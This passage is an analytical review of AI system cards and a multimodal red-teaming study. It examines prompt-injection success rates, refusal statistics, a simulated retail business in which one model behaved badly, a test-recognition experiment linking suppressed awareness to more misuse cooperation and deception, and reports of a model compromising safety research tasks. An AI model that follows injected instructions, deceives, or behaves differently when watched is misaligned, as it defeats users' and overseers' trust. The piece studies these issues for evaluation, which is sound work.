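The critic notes that Opus 4.8 nonetheless beat Mythos Preview on two of these tests. In one, the models made predictions about genetic sequences, and Opus 4.8's had a correlation of 0.786 with the true results, against 0.768 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic discounts this partly because it considers the most promising 5% of sequences more relevant to real use, and Mythos Preview did better on those (0.214 against −0.029). That is sensible, but the result is exploratory because Anthropic added this measure after finding that it separated recent models better. Anthropic kept the original measures for its formal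 benchmarks.

#### Whether safeguards closed the gap

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 resists prompt injection less well than Opus 4.7. In a prompt injection, someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads during a task. According to the system card's summary, safeguards close the gap between the models in practice.

The summary seems too broad, because it doesn't fit a computer-use test that the critic cites. With safeguards on and 200 attempts allowed, attacks succeeded 57% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 14.3% of the time against Opus 4.7. The critic's description of this as a fourfold rise also needs caution, because the test may have had only 14 scenarios. The percentages match 8 and 2 successes out of 14, which would give a *p*-value of about 0.05 for the difference.

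Other results for agents have no margins of error in the card, whether they favour Opus 4.8 or not:

- When people asked for malicious code, Opus 4.8 refused 95.1% of the time and Opus 4.7 refused 91.2%. Anthropic ran 61 prompts ten times each, so the gap is equivalent to a change on fewer than three prompts.
- On malicious computer tasks, Opus 4.8 refused 81.7% of the time and Opus 4.7 refused 89.3%. This test had 112 tasks, each run twice. If the two runs of a task usually gave the same result, the interval for the difference could include zero.

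The critic accepts the first of these as an improvement and the second as a regression. The evidence for both is fairly weak.

#### Explanations of the model's behaviour

The critique also describes two causal explanations from Anthropic. Opus 4.7 behaved badly in a simulated retail business, and Opus 4.8 did not. Anthropic attributes the difference to removing some training on business skills and on dealing with adversarial agents. Opus 4.8 was also worse at running the business, as expected if the explanation is right. This makes the explanation more plausible, but the two models differ in other ways, and a much better test would be to train a version of Opus 4.8 with the old material.

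Anthropic also repeated its test-recognition experiment with Opus 4.8. Suppressing recognition moderately increased cooperation with misuse and unprompted deception, but one of the meaningless control patterns reduced the model's remarks about testing roughly as much as the real patterns did. The critic concludes that such remarks may become less frequent because the model was disturbed, not because recognition was removed. This is a good objection, and it applies equally to the claim that the experiment proves Opus 4.8 behaves well only when watched.

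Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* makes a similar complaint about a later card. According to the analysis, UK government testers found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but Anthropic reported this without emphasis, under a reassuring headline. The reviewers found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. They also found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal software, large computing budgets or settings that the company doesn't offer to the public.

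### What outsiders can claim from their own tests

Outsiders can instead run a fixed set of prompts on each release. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, by Casey Ford, Madison Van Doren and Emily Dix of the data company Appen, does this for four families of models that accept text and images. Twenty-six professional red-teamers, people who try to make models misbehave, wrote 726 prompts. Half were text only, and half paired the same request with an image. The researchers collected one response per prompt from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus, and later from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni.

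Annotators who didn't know which model had written a response rated its harm from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"). The researchers report that attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models, and less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. The table uses their published counts to compare the models at higher levels of severity as well. It gives the share of ratings at or above each level, with the older model first.

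| Family | Mildly harmful or worse | Moderately harmful or worse | Very harmful or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 19.2% → 26.6% | 15.2% → 12.7% | 9.4% → 5.5% |
| Claude | 10.7% → 19.1% | 5.7% → 8.2% | 3.2% → 4.4% |
| Pixtral | 62.4% → 54.9% | 53.4% → 43.4% | 37.6% → 29.2% |
| Qwen | 38.6% → 33.9% | 30.9% → 26.9% | 20.5% → 18.2% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o only if mildly harmful responses count, since its share of more serious ratings was lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than Sonnet 3.5 at all three levels in the table, although its share of "extremely harmful" ratings was slightly lower. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's report that Sonnet 4.5 improved on Sonnet 4, which used different prompts and a different model for comparison.

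A change in how GPT models decline requests may explain the mixed result. Generic refusals such as "I can't help with that" account for 63% of the ratings for GPT-4o and 0.4% for GPT-5. GPT-5 gives safe-completions instead, and annotators may well have found some of this partial help mildly harmful. They also gave exactly the same rating less often for GPT-5 (62% of the time) than for GPT-4o (79%). This explanation fits the data, but the study can't confirm it.

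#### Problems in the comparison

The two phases seem to have had different annotators, since 17 people rated the older models, 12 rated the newer ones, and the statistical analysis includes 29 in total. If the second group was stricter, every newer model would look worse. The mixed model partly accounts for this, and the standard error for comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o (0.24) is about four times as large as for comparing two models in the same phase (0.06 to 0.07). But the mixed model still assumes that the two groups were equally strict on average.

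Harmful ratings fell for Pixtral and Qwen, so stricter annotators can't be the full explanation. But strictness might matter most for borderline responses, which make up a larger share of the harmful ratings for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The paper also gives inconsistent figures for GPT-4o's attack success rate, which affects its conclusions. The main text gives 6.7% for prompts with images and 4.3% for text-only prompts, but an appendix gives 9% and 30%. The appendix is probably correct, because *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), which covers the first phase, also found that GPT-4o's responses were more harmful on text-only prompts. The main text's figures would also make the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 much larger than the reported 8 points.

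The abstract states that Claude models appeared safest "due to high refusal rates", which is a causal claim. Generic refusals make up 13% of the ratings for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and about 1% for Sonnet 4.5, compared with 63% for GPT-4o. These counts don't support the abstract's explanation, although Claude may have declined many requests in its own words, which the annotators did not count as generic refusals.

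#### A claim that needs no knowledge of training

The researchers acknowledge that they can't attribute differences in behaviour to particular training methods, because they used the models through interfaces that reveal nothing about training or moderation. They can still make a claim about the versions:

On 726 adversarial prompts, 19% of ratings for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were "mildly harmful" or worse, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Different annotators rated the two models.

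This finding is useful to a company deciding whether to upgrade, and it gives Anthropic a reason to investigate. It doesn't support a claim that new training data or a weaker refusal policy caused the rise. The word "drift" in the title suggests gradual change in a single system, but some of these pairs are quite different products. Pixtral Large, for instance, is much bigger than Pixtral 12B.

The researchers could strengthen the claim without help from the developers by having the second group of annotators rate a sample of the older models' responses. If those annotators also rated Claude Sonnet 3.5's responses as less harmful than Sonnet 4.5's, a change in the annotators' standards would no longer plausibly explain the difference.
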